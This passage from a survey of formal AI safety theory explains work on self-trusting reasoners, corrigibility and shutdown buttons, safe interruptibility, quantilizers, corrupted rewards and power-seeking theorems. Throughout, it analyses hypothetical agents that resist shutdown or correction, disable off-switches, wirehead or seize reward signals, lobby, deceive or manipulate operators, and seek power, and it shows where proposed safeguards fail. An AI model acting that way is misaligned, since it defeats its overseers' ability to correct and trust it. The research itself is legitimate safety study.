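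Löb's theorem does not block this, because outer HOL assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists and inner HOL does not. Such a cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by combining them or by collecting all their subsets. Set theorists often study this assumption, but they cannot prove it from their standard axioms. But the descent remains. If outer HOL assumes n + 1 such cardinals, it can trust proofs that assume only n.

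Fallenstein and Kumar therefore added a version of the unknown-number device, which they call model polymorphism. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. The designers need the reflection principle only once if updates must leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, but each version needs the principle again if updates may change the mechanism too.

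Their scheme requires each update to come with a proof that, for every number t, if there are t nested cardinals, then the new version and its successors are safe for t updates. Given such a proof, Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem implies that the new version really is safe for t updates, as long as there are t + 1 cardinals. The extra cardinal is needed for the update that has just happened. The same rule therefore works for every version, but it requires assuming that there are enough cardinals for every t. One way to justify this is to assume a Mahlo cardinal, which is much larger.

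All of this runs in HOL4, so it is a firmer result than an argument on paper. But Fallenstein and Kumar did not build the operating system, and they left a self-modifying program to future work. "Safe" in their theorems is a placeholder for any relation between two quantities, and in their simplest example it means only that one number is not one more than another.

Milawa, an earlier theorem prover, could replace its entire proof checker, but it required a proof that the new checker would accept only statements the old one could prove. Fallenstein and Kumar thought their approach might allow a new checker to prove more than the old one, as long as everything it accepted was true.

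### Logical induction

The function P in the 2013 paper belongs to a reasoner that has already worked out everything its axioms imply. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a reasoner that needs time to work out such implications. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from basic mathematics, so standard probability theory requires a perfect reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not calculated the digit would more sensibly put the probability of a 7 at 10%.

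Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI treat probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Each day, a theorem prover publishes more theorems, the market sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader is a program whose orders depend on the prices so far. The time it takes to compute its orders for day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

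Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the theorem prover publishes a proof on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk, and after day 10 it gains 50 cents a day forever. This trader exploits the market, meaning that its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains do not. Gains and losses count as possible if they occur under some assignment of truth values that the published theorems still allow. The logical induction criterion is that no trader of the permitted kind exploits the market. A reasoner whose probabilities meet the criterion is a logical inductor.

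Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can produce such prices. Each day, their algorithm takes a growing list of traders, gives each one a limited budget and combines them into a single large trader. It then searches for prices that let this trader gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. These amounts add up to no more than $1 over all time, so neither the large trader nor any trader within it can exploit the market. A fixed-point theorem again guarantees that suitable prices exist. This time the algorithm can find them by trying one set after another, because only finitely many sentences matter on a given day and approximate prices are good enough.

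A small change in price must also cause only a small change in traders' orders. This lets the market set a price for the sentence "my price on day n is below 50 cents". A trader that buys the share when it is cheap and sells when it is expensive must do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. Over a long series of such sentences, the price approaches 50 cents. The 2013 paper gave L the same value, but now a program can calculate the prices.

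The self-trust theorem says, roughly:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, with an error that shrinks towards zero over time

Suppose a logical inductor now assigns φ a low probability. If it conditions on its later self being more than 95% sure of φ, it will eventually assign φ a probability of at least about 95%. It can therefore defer to reasoning it has not yet done, which the proof-based parent could not do.

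The exact theorem makes an exception for paradoxes. Let φ be the sentence "tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the inductor learned that tomorrow's probability would be 50% or more, it should conclude that φ is false, rather than at least 50% likely. The theorem therefore uses a threshold that takes effect gradually, so cases very close to 50% count only in part.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a short version of their work on logical induction, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". This guarantee is asymptotic. It applies to long series of sentences that a program can generate quickly, and does not cover any particular sentence on any particular day. An agent deciding on day 1,000 whether to accept a successor could not tell from the theorem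 whether its self-trust was justified yet.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence, how long its price takes to come within any given distance of $1. The price of an unprovable sentence never gets arbitrarily close to $1, so the program could also detect unprovable sentences. It could therefore decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible.

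Garrabrant and colleagues stated that logical inductors were not meant for practical use, and called their running time "abysmal". They compared logical inductors with Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run but which resembles useful methods that combine the advice of many predictors. They hoped logical inductors would lead to practical methods too. Their algorithm forms beliefs but does not choose actions or decide which questions to think about next.

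### Tiling for agents that maximize expected utility

In 2025, Demski and colleagues tried to show that an agent choosing actions by expected utility would not change its own decision rule. They used updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

In one standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads has an expected gain of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Under most decision theories, the agent should not pay once the coin has landed heads, so an agent that followed one of them would want to rewrite itself before the toss. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no reason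 to rewrite itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any plan that includes rewriting itself, another plan then produces the same behaviour without the rewriting and has the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found this result unsatisfying because the agent works out all its later decisions in advance and never has to trust a decision it cannot foresee.

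In the other version, the agent chooses one response at a time and is unsure of the rest. It may then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose that it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, although green twice would pay more. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude cases like this. The paper's most informative theorem assumes that:

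- Each self-modification changes the response to just one other situation and doesn't force any further self-modification.
- Changing a response in this way is worth exactly as much as if the agent were going to respond that way anyway.
- The agent is certain that the response it will choose on its own in another situation is also the best one in combination with its present choice.
- The agent knows that it will follow the same decision rule later, but need not know what it will choose.
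- When the agent knows only that it will choose the best response, it expects at least as good a result as if it knew which response that was.

These assumptions imply that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may still do so when indifferent. The first assumption excludes the rewrites that worried Yudkowsky, which can change everything an agent does afterwards. Demski and colleagues call the last assumption "almost a violation" of the Vingean principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

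The proof also requires the agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 reflection principle was designed for this kind of reasoning, but no computer can run it. Logical induction is computable, but its early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a problem because an updateless agent acts on the commitments its earliest self would have made. An updateless agent would also have to consider the different beliefs it might come to hold, but on any given day a full description of a logical inductor's beliefs is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with this size problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough for a better tiling theorem, which they expect to be "still woefully unrealistic".

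## Theorems about ideal learners that keep their goals and accept interruption, 2011–2019

While MIRI worked on self-trust, other researchers studied ideal reinforcement learners, which have more computing power than any real machine. The researchers asked whether such a learner would pursue the goal its designers intended, keep that goal when able to rewrite it, and let people switch it off.

### AIXI

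Most of this work builds on AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. It considers every program consistent with its observations and rewards so far and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward under these weights.

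No computer can run AIXI, because doing so would require working out what infinitely many programs do, including some that never finish. Ring and Orseau argue in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) that such agents are still worth studying, because only an uncomputable agent can be guaranteed to find the best strategy, and its performance is therefore an upper limit on what computable agents can achieve.

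### Agents that control their own inputs

Ring and Orseau gave agents of this kind a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace the observations from its environment with any others it chooses. A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can use the box to set its reward to the maximum, 1, at every step.

Let p be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step, while not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes the agent would earn full reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 67% if r is 0.5 and about 91% if r is 0.9. An agent certain it has the box will use it unless it already earns the maximum reward without it.

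Ring and Orseau argued that two other agents would also use the box, one that aims to see a particular series of observations and one that tries to predict its observations correctly. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself. They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general AI. But such an agent would seek knowledge even if its experiments hurt people.

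Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because the box supplies full reward for as long as the code survives. An engineer who came to disconnect the box would be a threat to the agent. In their model, overseers are just part of the environment. They presented most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs.

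### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traced the problem to utility functions that depend only on observations. He proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of the world in that model.

In one of his examples, the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts a two-valued variable, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that observes the variable can be sure of three predictions in every four and has to guess the other, so it averages (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrote its observations, it would lose track of the variable and average only 0.5, so it doesn't overwrite them. If the score had depended on the observations instead, the agent could have made them match every prediction.

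Hibbard showed this for two small examples but did not prove it for a general class of agents. The argument also requires the agent to keep needing information. Hibbard noted that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything, so it loses nothing by blinding itself.

The designers also have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find something in its model that matches "John Smith" and "healthy", and may find nothing or the wrong thing. In his summary, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard warns that an inaccurate model causes simpler disasters, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

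Hibbard also proved that an agent will not choose to change its utility function, whether or not that function is model-based. He assumed that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement.

### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the result depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets it submit a command that changes its utility function to one that is always 1.

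Suppose that it earns 1 for each win, now wins half its games, and would win none if it stopped trying. Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which would value the command differently:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge later games | Who it expects to choose its later moves | Value per game without the command | Value per game with the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present or its future self | 0.5 | 1 |
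| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present self | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Its future self | 0.5 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent submits the command. The ignorant agent does not realize that the command would change how it plays, so it is indifferent and may submit it by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its later self would have no reason to win, which is a loss according to its present utility function.

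Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best actions by the original utility function. Unlike Hibbard, they did not need to assume that the agent avoids changes that make no difference. The designers also don't have to penalize self-modification, so the agent can still make its code faster. Everitt and colleagues called the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since such an agent by definition maximizes what its designers measure.

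The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do. It also doesn't stop the chess agent from altering the chess program to report a win every time. This is the same problem as the delusion box, because it changes the agent's input and leaves its utility function as it was. The model also doesn't include anyone else who might change the utility function. If the designers tried to fix a mistake in it, a realistic agent would resist them for the same reason it refuses the command.

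### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already looked for a way to remove the motive for such resistance. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an overseer ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very capable AI would first take control of the explosives or the overseer.

Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function to make it indifferent to whether the explosives go off. Among possible worlds with the same history up to the moment when the explosives either go off or don't, let U₁ be the AI's expected utility if they go off and U₀ its expected utility if they don't. The adjustment adds U₀ − U₁ to the utility of every world with an explosion, so the expected utility is U₀ in both cases. Armstrong proved that the AI then acts the same way whatever the probability of the explosion, and so gains nothing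 by disarming the explosives. He preferred to have a random physical event, such as a quantum measurement, set them off, because its probability would stay fixed. He also warned that a self-improving AI might find ways to undermine the adjustment.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, with Armstrong as one of the co-authors, turned this into a general research problem. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they studied the simplest correction, a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function U that would:

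- make the agent shut down when somebody presses the button
- give it no reason to prevent this
- give it no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it
- make it build helpers and successors only if they obey the button too
- otherwise make it pursue its normal goal

In their model, the agent takes an action a, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts once more. Let U_N be the utility function for normal work and U_S one that rewards shutting down. The compensated utility is:

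U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N, given no press, after a] − E[U_S, given a press, after a]

Suppose normal work is worth 100, shutting down is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. The agent can block the button, but doing so lowers its utility by 1. Without compensation, leaving the button alone is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 10 = 55, while blocking it is worth 99, so the agent blocks it. With compensation, f is 90 and leaving the button alone is worth 100 whether or not anybody presses it. Blocking is still worth only 99, so the agent leaves the button alone. If somebody does press it, f is already fixed and cannot affect the agent's second choice, so the agent maximizes U_S by shutting down.

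### What indifference fails to secure

The same calculation shows why the agent would not maintain its own off switch. Suppose it is writing software for some heavy machinery. Adding a function that stops the machinery when the button is pressed would lower U_N by 0.01. Without that function, the machinery would keep running after a shutdown, and U_S would be −1,000 instead of 10. But f would rise to 1,100 to compensate, and the total would still be 100. With the stop function the total is 99.99, so the agent leaves it out. Soares and colleagues proved that no loss in U_S, however large, can outweigh any loss in U_N, however small.

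The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a strange reason to press it. Suppose that U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, the compensated utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, when U_N is 10, so the compensated utility is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm cannot affect the coin. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press it. If it expected people to press the button after *good* news, it would have a reason to change those people.

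Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix the second fault, but they saw the first as central to the method. They also had no satisfactory definition of shutting down. An AI putting up a building might endanger people by stopping its cranes immediately, but dismantling everything safely could keep it running for days.

They rejected two other approaches. Merely penalizing deception would give the agent a reason to search for forms of deception that the penalty did not cover. They also thought making the agent uncertain about its goal was not enough, though Russell's group later based its off-switch game on that idea. They concluded nobody had yet solved even the shutdown problem.

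*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops one of the five requirements, the rule against encouraging people to use the shutdown button, because an agent may be right to encourage this when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman presented a corrected design that he said met all five requirements. He tested it on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. At each step, the factory can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps, people press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can give up one car's worth of production to lobby for a later press. If one round of lobbying delays the press by a step, the agent loses 2 and gains 10, so an agent without the correction lobbies.

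When the button is pressed, Holtman's correction gives the agent a reward equal to the difference between what it could have expected under the old rewards and what it can expect under the new ones. In his simulations, the corrected agent built petrol cars until the button was pressed and electric cars afterwards, and it never lobbied to influence the button press.

Soares and colleagues had treated the utility function as outside the world, where nothing could damage it. Holtman put it inside the agent's computer, so the agent has a reason to protect both the function and the correction it contains. A large enough bribe can still overcome this protection. In one simulation, a creature Holtman calls the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes the correction. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward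 function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. He warned that a large penalty would also let an attacker extort cars by threatening to change the function.

Holtman therefore proved his result only for worlds in which the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function unchanged. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) suggests that some such restriction is necessary. It proves that if an agent simply maximizes total discounted reward, no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment of a broad class. In those environments, the agent can permanently replace its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward it could normally earn.

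Holtman's claim about helpers is weaker than his others. An extra term in the reward discourages the agent from building an unstoppable petrol-car line, but not an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because the new rewards depend on the number of finished cars. For such cases, he assumed that an advanced agent would usually want to keep control of its helpers anyway.

Although the simulated agent predicts its overseers perfectly, the correction stops it from lobbying them about the button. But the correction does not remove other incentives to disable the button that may arise from the agent's normal goal. If disabling it raised production by 1%, the agent would do so. Holtman therefore designed the button so that tampering with it always uses up resources.

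### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied agents that people repeatedly interrupt while they are still learning. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 on average, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay inside and sort, though nobody wanted to change its task.

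In their remedy, the operator interrupts the robot by temporarily replacing its policy, rather than by moving it or changing its reward, so that the robot itself "decides" to return. A learning method is safely interruptible if, despite such interruptions, in the limit the policy it learns is as good as the best policy for a world in which nobody will interrupt again.

Whether a method has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action as:

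reward now + γ × value of the best action available next

Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that the robot actually takes next:

reward now + γ × value of the action taken next

Suppose the robot has just gone outside. The best action there is to carry a box, for a reward of 1, but half the time the operator makes it turn back, for a reward of 0. If we ignore discounting and later rewards, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1, because it uses the value of the best action available even when the robot is made to turn back. Sarsa gives it a value of 0.5, so the robot learns to sort boxes instead, for a reward of 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by having Sarsa update with an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even when the operator has imposed a different one.

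The result requires replacing the policy. If the operator instead carried the robot inside, even Q-learning would treat this as something that happens outside when it rains, and would learn to avoid it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test of safe interruptibility in which an agent can step on a button that disables its interruption. Q-learning is indifferent to the button, but Sarsa is not, nor are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and are now common in training language models. Some algorithms that fail the test can be made safe with a simple change, but Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether all of them could.

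The theorem about Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each of which the robot can reach from any other. This excludes permanent damage, which is one of the main things a red button is meant to prevent. The robot must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, so the chance that an interruption signal takes effect has to start below 100% and approach it only gradually.

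### An ideal agent that accepts interruption

Orseau and Armstrong also wanted a result for much more general environments. AIXI was a poor candidate because it may explore too little to find the best policy, even without interruptions. They instead used another uncomputable agent, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2011. It keeps a list of possible environments, acts on the first one that fits everything it has seen, and occasionally explores at random for a while.

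Orseau and Armstrong proved that, with small changes, this agent is safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment. The guarantee is weaker than the one for Q-learning. The agent's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero, but it may still make serious mistakes, though increasingly rarely. The theorem accounts for permanent mistakes only by comparing the agent with the best policy available from its current situation.

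In this proof, a signal at step t takes effect with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1). After a million steps, the agent would still ignore about 7% of signals. Each step has a new random draw, so an operator who keeps signalling will soon succeed, but even a one-step delay may be too long if the robot is at the edge of a cliff.

Orseau and Armstrong presented the theorem as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. It shows that great intelligence alone does not imply resistance, but the agent in the proof learns as if each interruption were its own choice and would never happen again. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the method requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. An agent that models its operator could predict when a signal will come and what the signal will do, and the theorem does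 not establish how that agent would plan.

Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* treats interruptibility as one part of corrigibility. An interruptible agent must not learn to avoid future interruptions, but it need not be honest with its operators or make its helpers obey them. A warehouse robot could meet Orseau and Armstrong's definition and still falsely tell its operator that the shelves were empty, if that brought it more boxes to carry.

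## Theorems about ideal learners that are cautious or limited, 2015–2022

Researchers working on utility indifference and interruption tried to give an agent a goal that was compatible with being corrected. Others expected the goal to be wrong somewhere and looked for ways to limit the harm an agent could do by pursuing it. They studied agents that optimize less hard, ask for help, plan for the worst case or consider only the near future.

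### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative to agents that always choose the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent might cause a crash if it had to make money on the stock market, because its utility depended only on the money. Taylor's agent, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which is a probability distribution over the actions of a trusted source, such as a human trader. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth of what the trader might do.

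Let P(a) be the probability that the trader takes action a. The quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1 again. Its own probability of taking a is therefore never more than P(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that a would do, which is never negative and which nobody needs to know. Then:

quantilizer's expected harm ≤ Σ [P(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × trader's expected harm

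Suppose one in a million of the trader's actions would cause a crash costing $1 billion, so the trader's expected harm is $1,000. Even if all those actions rank in the top tenth, a 0.1-quantilizer takes one of them with probability at most ten in a million, so its expected harm is at most $10,000. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is $100,000. A maximizer might choose the crash with certainty. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the optimal strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

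*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The pick is probably safe even if you can't vouch for any particular apple. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but it offers little guidance on tasks that no human has tried.

Taylor found that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose a harmful scheme takes six trades, and the trader would make each with probability 10%, so the trader would complete the scheme one time in a million. If each trade has the highest utility at its turn, it makes up the whole top tenth, and a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses one trade at a time always completes the scheme. If it instead chose once among complete plans, it would complete the scheme at most ten times in a million.

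### Learning from a corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied learners whose reward signal is wrong in some states in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. They measured an agent's performance by its regret, or how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew everything about the world from the start.

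Their first theorem is an impossibility result. If the signal may be wrong in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. In one possible world these rewards are correct. In another, baking is worth 1 and showering 0, and the sensor misreports both. The robot behaves the same way in both worlds because it sees the same numbers. If it spends 70% of its time in the shower, it earns 0.7 per step in the first world and 0.3 in the second. However it divides its time, the two amounts add up to 1, so in at least one world it earns no more than 0.5 per step.

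Limiting the corruption does not help much by itself. Everitt and colleagues constructed worlds in which only two states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. In such a world with 2,000 states, average regret can reach 0.9995 out of a maximum of 1. This applies to an agent that maximizes the observed reward and, for nearly all starting beliefs, to one that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. The second agent eventually settles on the state that looks best. If that state is corrupt, the agent never corrects its mistake, because it learns about a state's reward only while in that state.

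The solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless. Everitt and colleagues proved that when at most k states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k different states. With k = 1, three states are enough, because at most one of the three observations can be wrong and the other two will agree. The robot might get such evidence from stories about human life, or from people's careful evaluations while it is in the lab. This method works against faulty sensors, but it fails if people themselves misjudge the shower, because the robot then receives the same error in every state.

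Quantilizing can help when richer feedback is unavailable. With 2,000 states, two of them corrupt, the agent would visit every state and then pick one at random from those with an observed reward of at least 0.968. If high rewards are common enough for at least 64 states to qualify, as Everitt and colleagues assume, the agent has about a 3% chance of picking a corrupt one, and its average regret is at most 0.06. Visiting every state is sensible only if the agent can leave all of them again.

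### Asking for help in a world with traps

A trap is a state that permanently reduces the reward an agent can get. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a, but earns nothing from then on once it takes action b. In another possible world, the effects of a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out. Many learning methods with proven performance guarantees explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

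Kosoy's agent can delegate an action to an adviser. It has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the adviser's behavior. Periodically, it picks one hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it lets the adviser act and learns from the result. It also drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

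The theorem assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. An adviser who avoided traps but otherwise chose at random would qualify. Let T be the number of steps ahead the agent effectively plans. Once T is large enough, the average regret is at most proportional to 1/T^¼, and the number of delegations grows roughly as T^¼. If T becomes 10,000 times as large, the limit on average regret falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

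Unlike most theorems about ideal learners, this result holds for a definite planning horizon, not only in the limit. However, with 100 times as many hypotheses, the bound on regret becomes more than 1,000 times as large, and T would have to grow more than a trillionfold to compensate. The analysis also covers only worlds with finitely many states.

### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many models of the world and infinitely many situations. Their agent gives each model a probability, which it updates as it learns. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. It hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person, if the mentor seems likely to do much better or if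 every option has a worst-case value of zero.

The main theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as a particular catastrophe. Imagine a "doomsday model" that matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Let w be the probability the agent gives this model at the start. Then:

probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does ≤ (1 − β)/w

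Until E happens, the doomsday model predicts everything as well as the true one, so no observation can make the agent favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the doomsday model remains among those the agent considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor.

If w is one in 100,000, a β of 99.99999% keeps the risk at or below 1%. With a β of 99.9%, the formula gives a limit of 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner protected only what somebody had listed. But w depends on the true world and on E, so the designers can't calculate it, and they can't use the theorem to check whether a particular β is high enough.

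Pessimism also discourages good events that have never happened before. Even so, Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor and asks for help less and less. It can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one yields twice as much reward, the agent learns to prefer that one. These results are asymptotic, and nobody can run the agent except with a very simple set of models. Cohen and Hutter hope for practical approximations, but they also cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

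### A learner with nothing to gain outside its room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent restrained by a short horizon and a sealed room. The agent runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. It can only show the operator text, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent maximizes only the reward from the current episode. Its rewards are final before its words could affect anything outside, so it gains nothing from power over the outside world.

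The agent has to believe this too. It might instead suppose that its reward is the number that ends up in the computer's memory, which somebody outside could change later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits the agent's experience just as well as the correct one. It would give the agent a reason to trick the operator into having the memory changed.

Cohen and colleagues therefore made the agent favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assumed that any accurate model in which the outside world affects the reward needs more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, they proved that if the preference for low-memory models is strong enough, the agent will almost certainly reach a point after which it uses only models that give it no reason to seek outside power. The theorem does not establish when that happens. To support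 their assumption, they observed that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, but this is weak evidence about models of an entire world.

The theorem also covers only the agent's goals, not the effects of following its advice. The operator rewards answers that seem convincing, and a convincing plan can do harm once someone uses it outside the room. Cohen and colleagues thought people could fix such deception by trial and error.

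### Most goals favour staying switched on

This agent was meant to be an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, the general form of Omohundro's argument that agents with almost any goal will tend to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis that does not depend on any particular goal in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any one of five states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different reward. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only a fifth of the possible ways to assign the five rewards to the states. In the other four-fifths, an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time avoids shutdown. With 1,000 possible final states, it avoids shutdown in 99.9% of the assignments.

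Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as the reward an agent can expect from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions. They proved that when one action leads to a copy of all the options another offers, plus some extra ones, the first action tends to give the agent more power and to be optimal for more reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding the ghosts is optimal for most reward functions, even if those functions look nothing like the game's own score.

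Here "most" counts every way of rearranging the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random, but they think it may be hard to find a reward function that avoids the problem. The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and they don't show when an agent that seeks power would take it from people. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the analysis to other ways of making decisions, including quantilizing. This is compatible with Taylor's bound on how far a quantilizer departs from its base distribution, because if that distribution already favours staying on, the quantilizer will too.

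Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to show that AI will disempower humanity. This objection is possible because a result about "most reward functions" may not hold for the ones that people would actually choose.

### The message and what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reached a more alarming conclusion about agents that learn their goal from reward. Suppose people send a robot a reward of 1 whenever a room is clean. The robot may conclude that its goal is to have a clean room or to receive the number 1. Every reward it has received fits both ideas, and no observation can refute the second. If it takes the second seriously, it has a reason to seize control of the reward signal.

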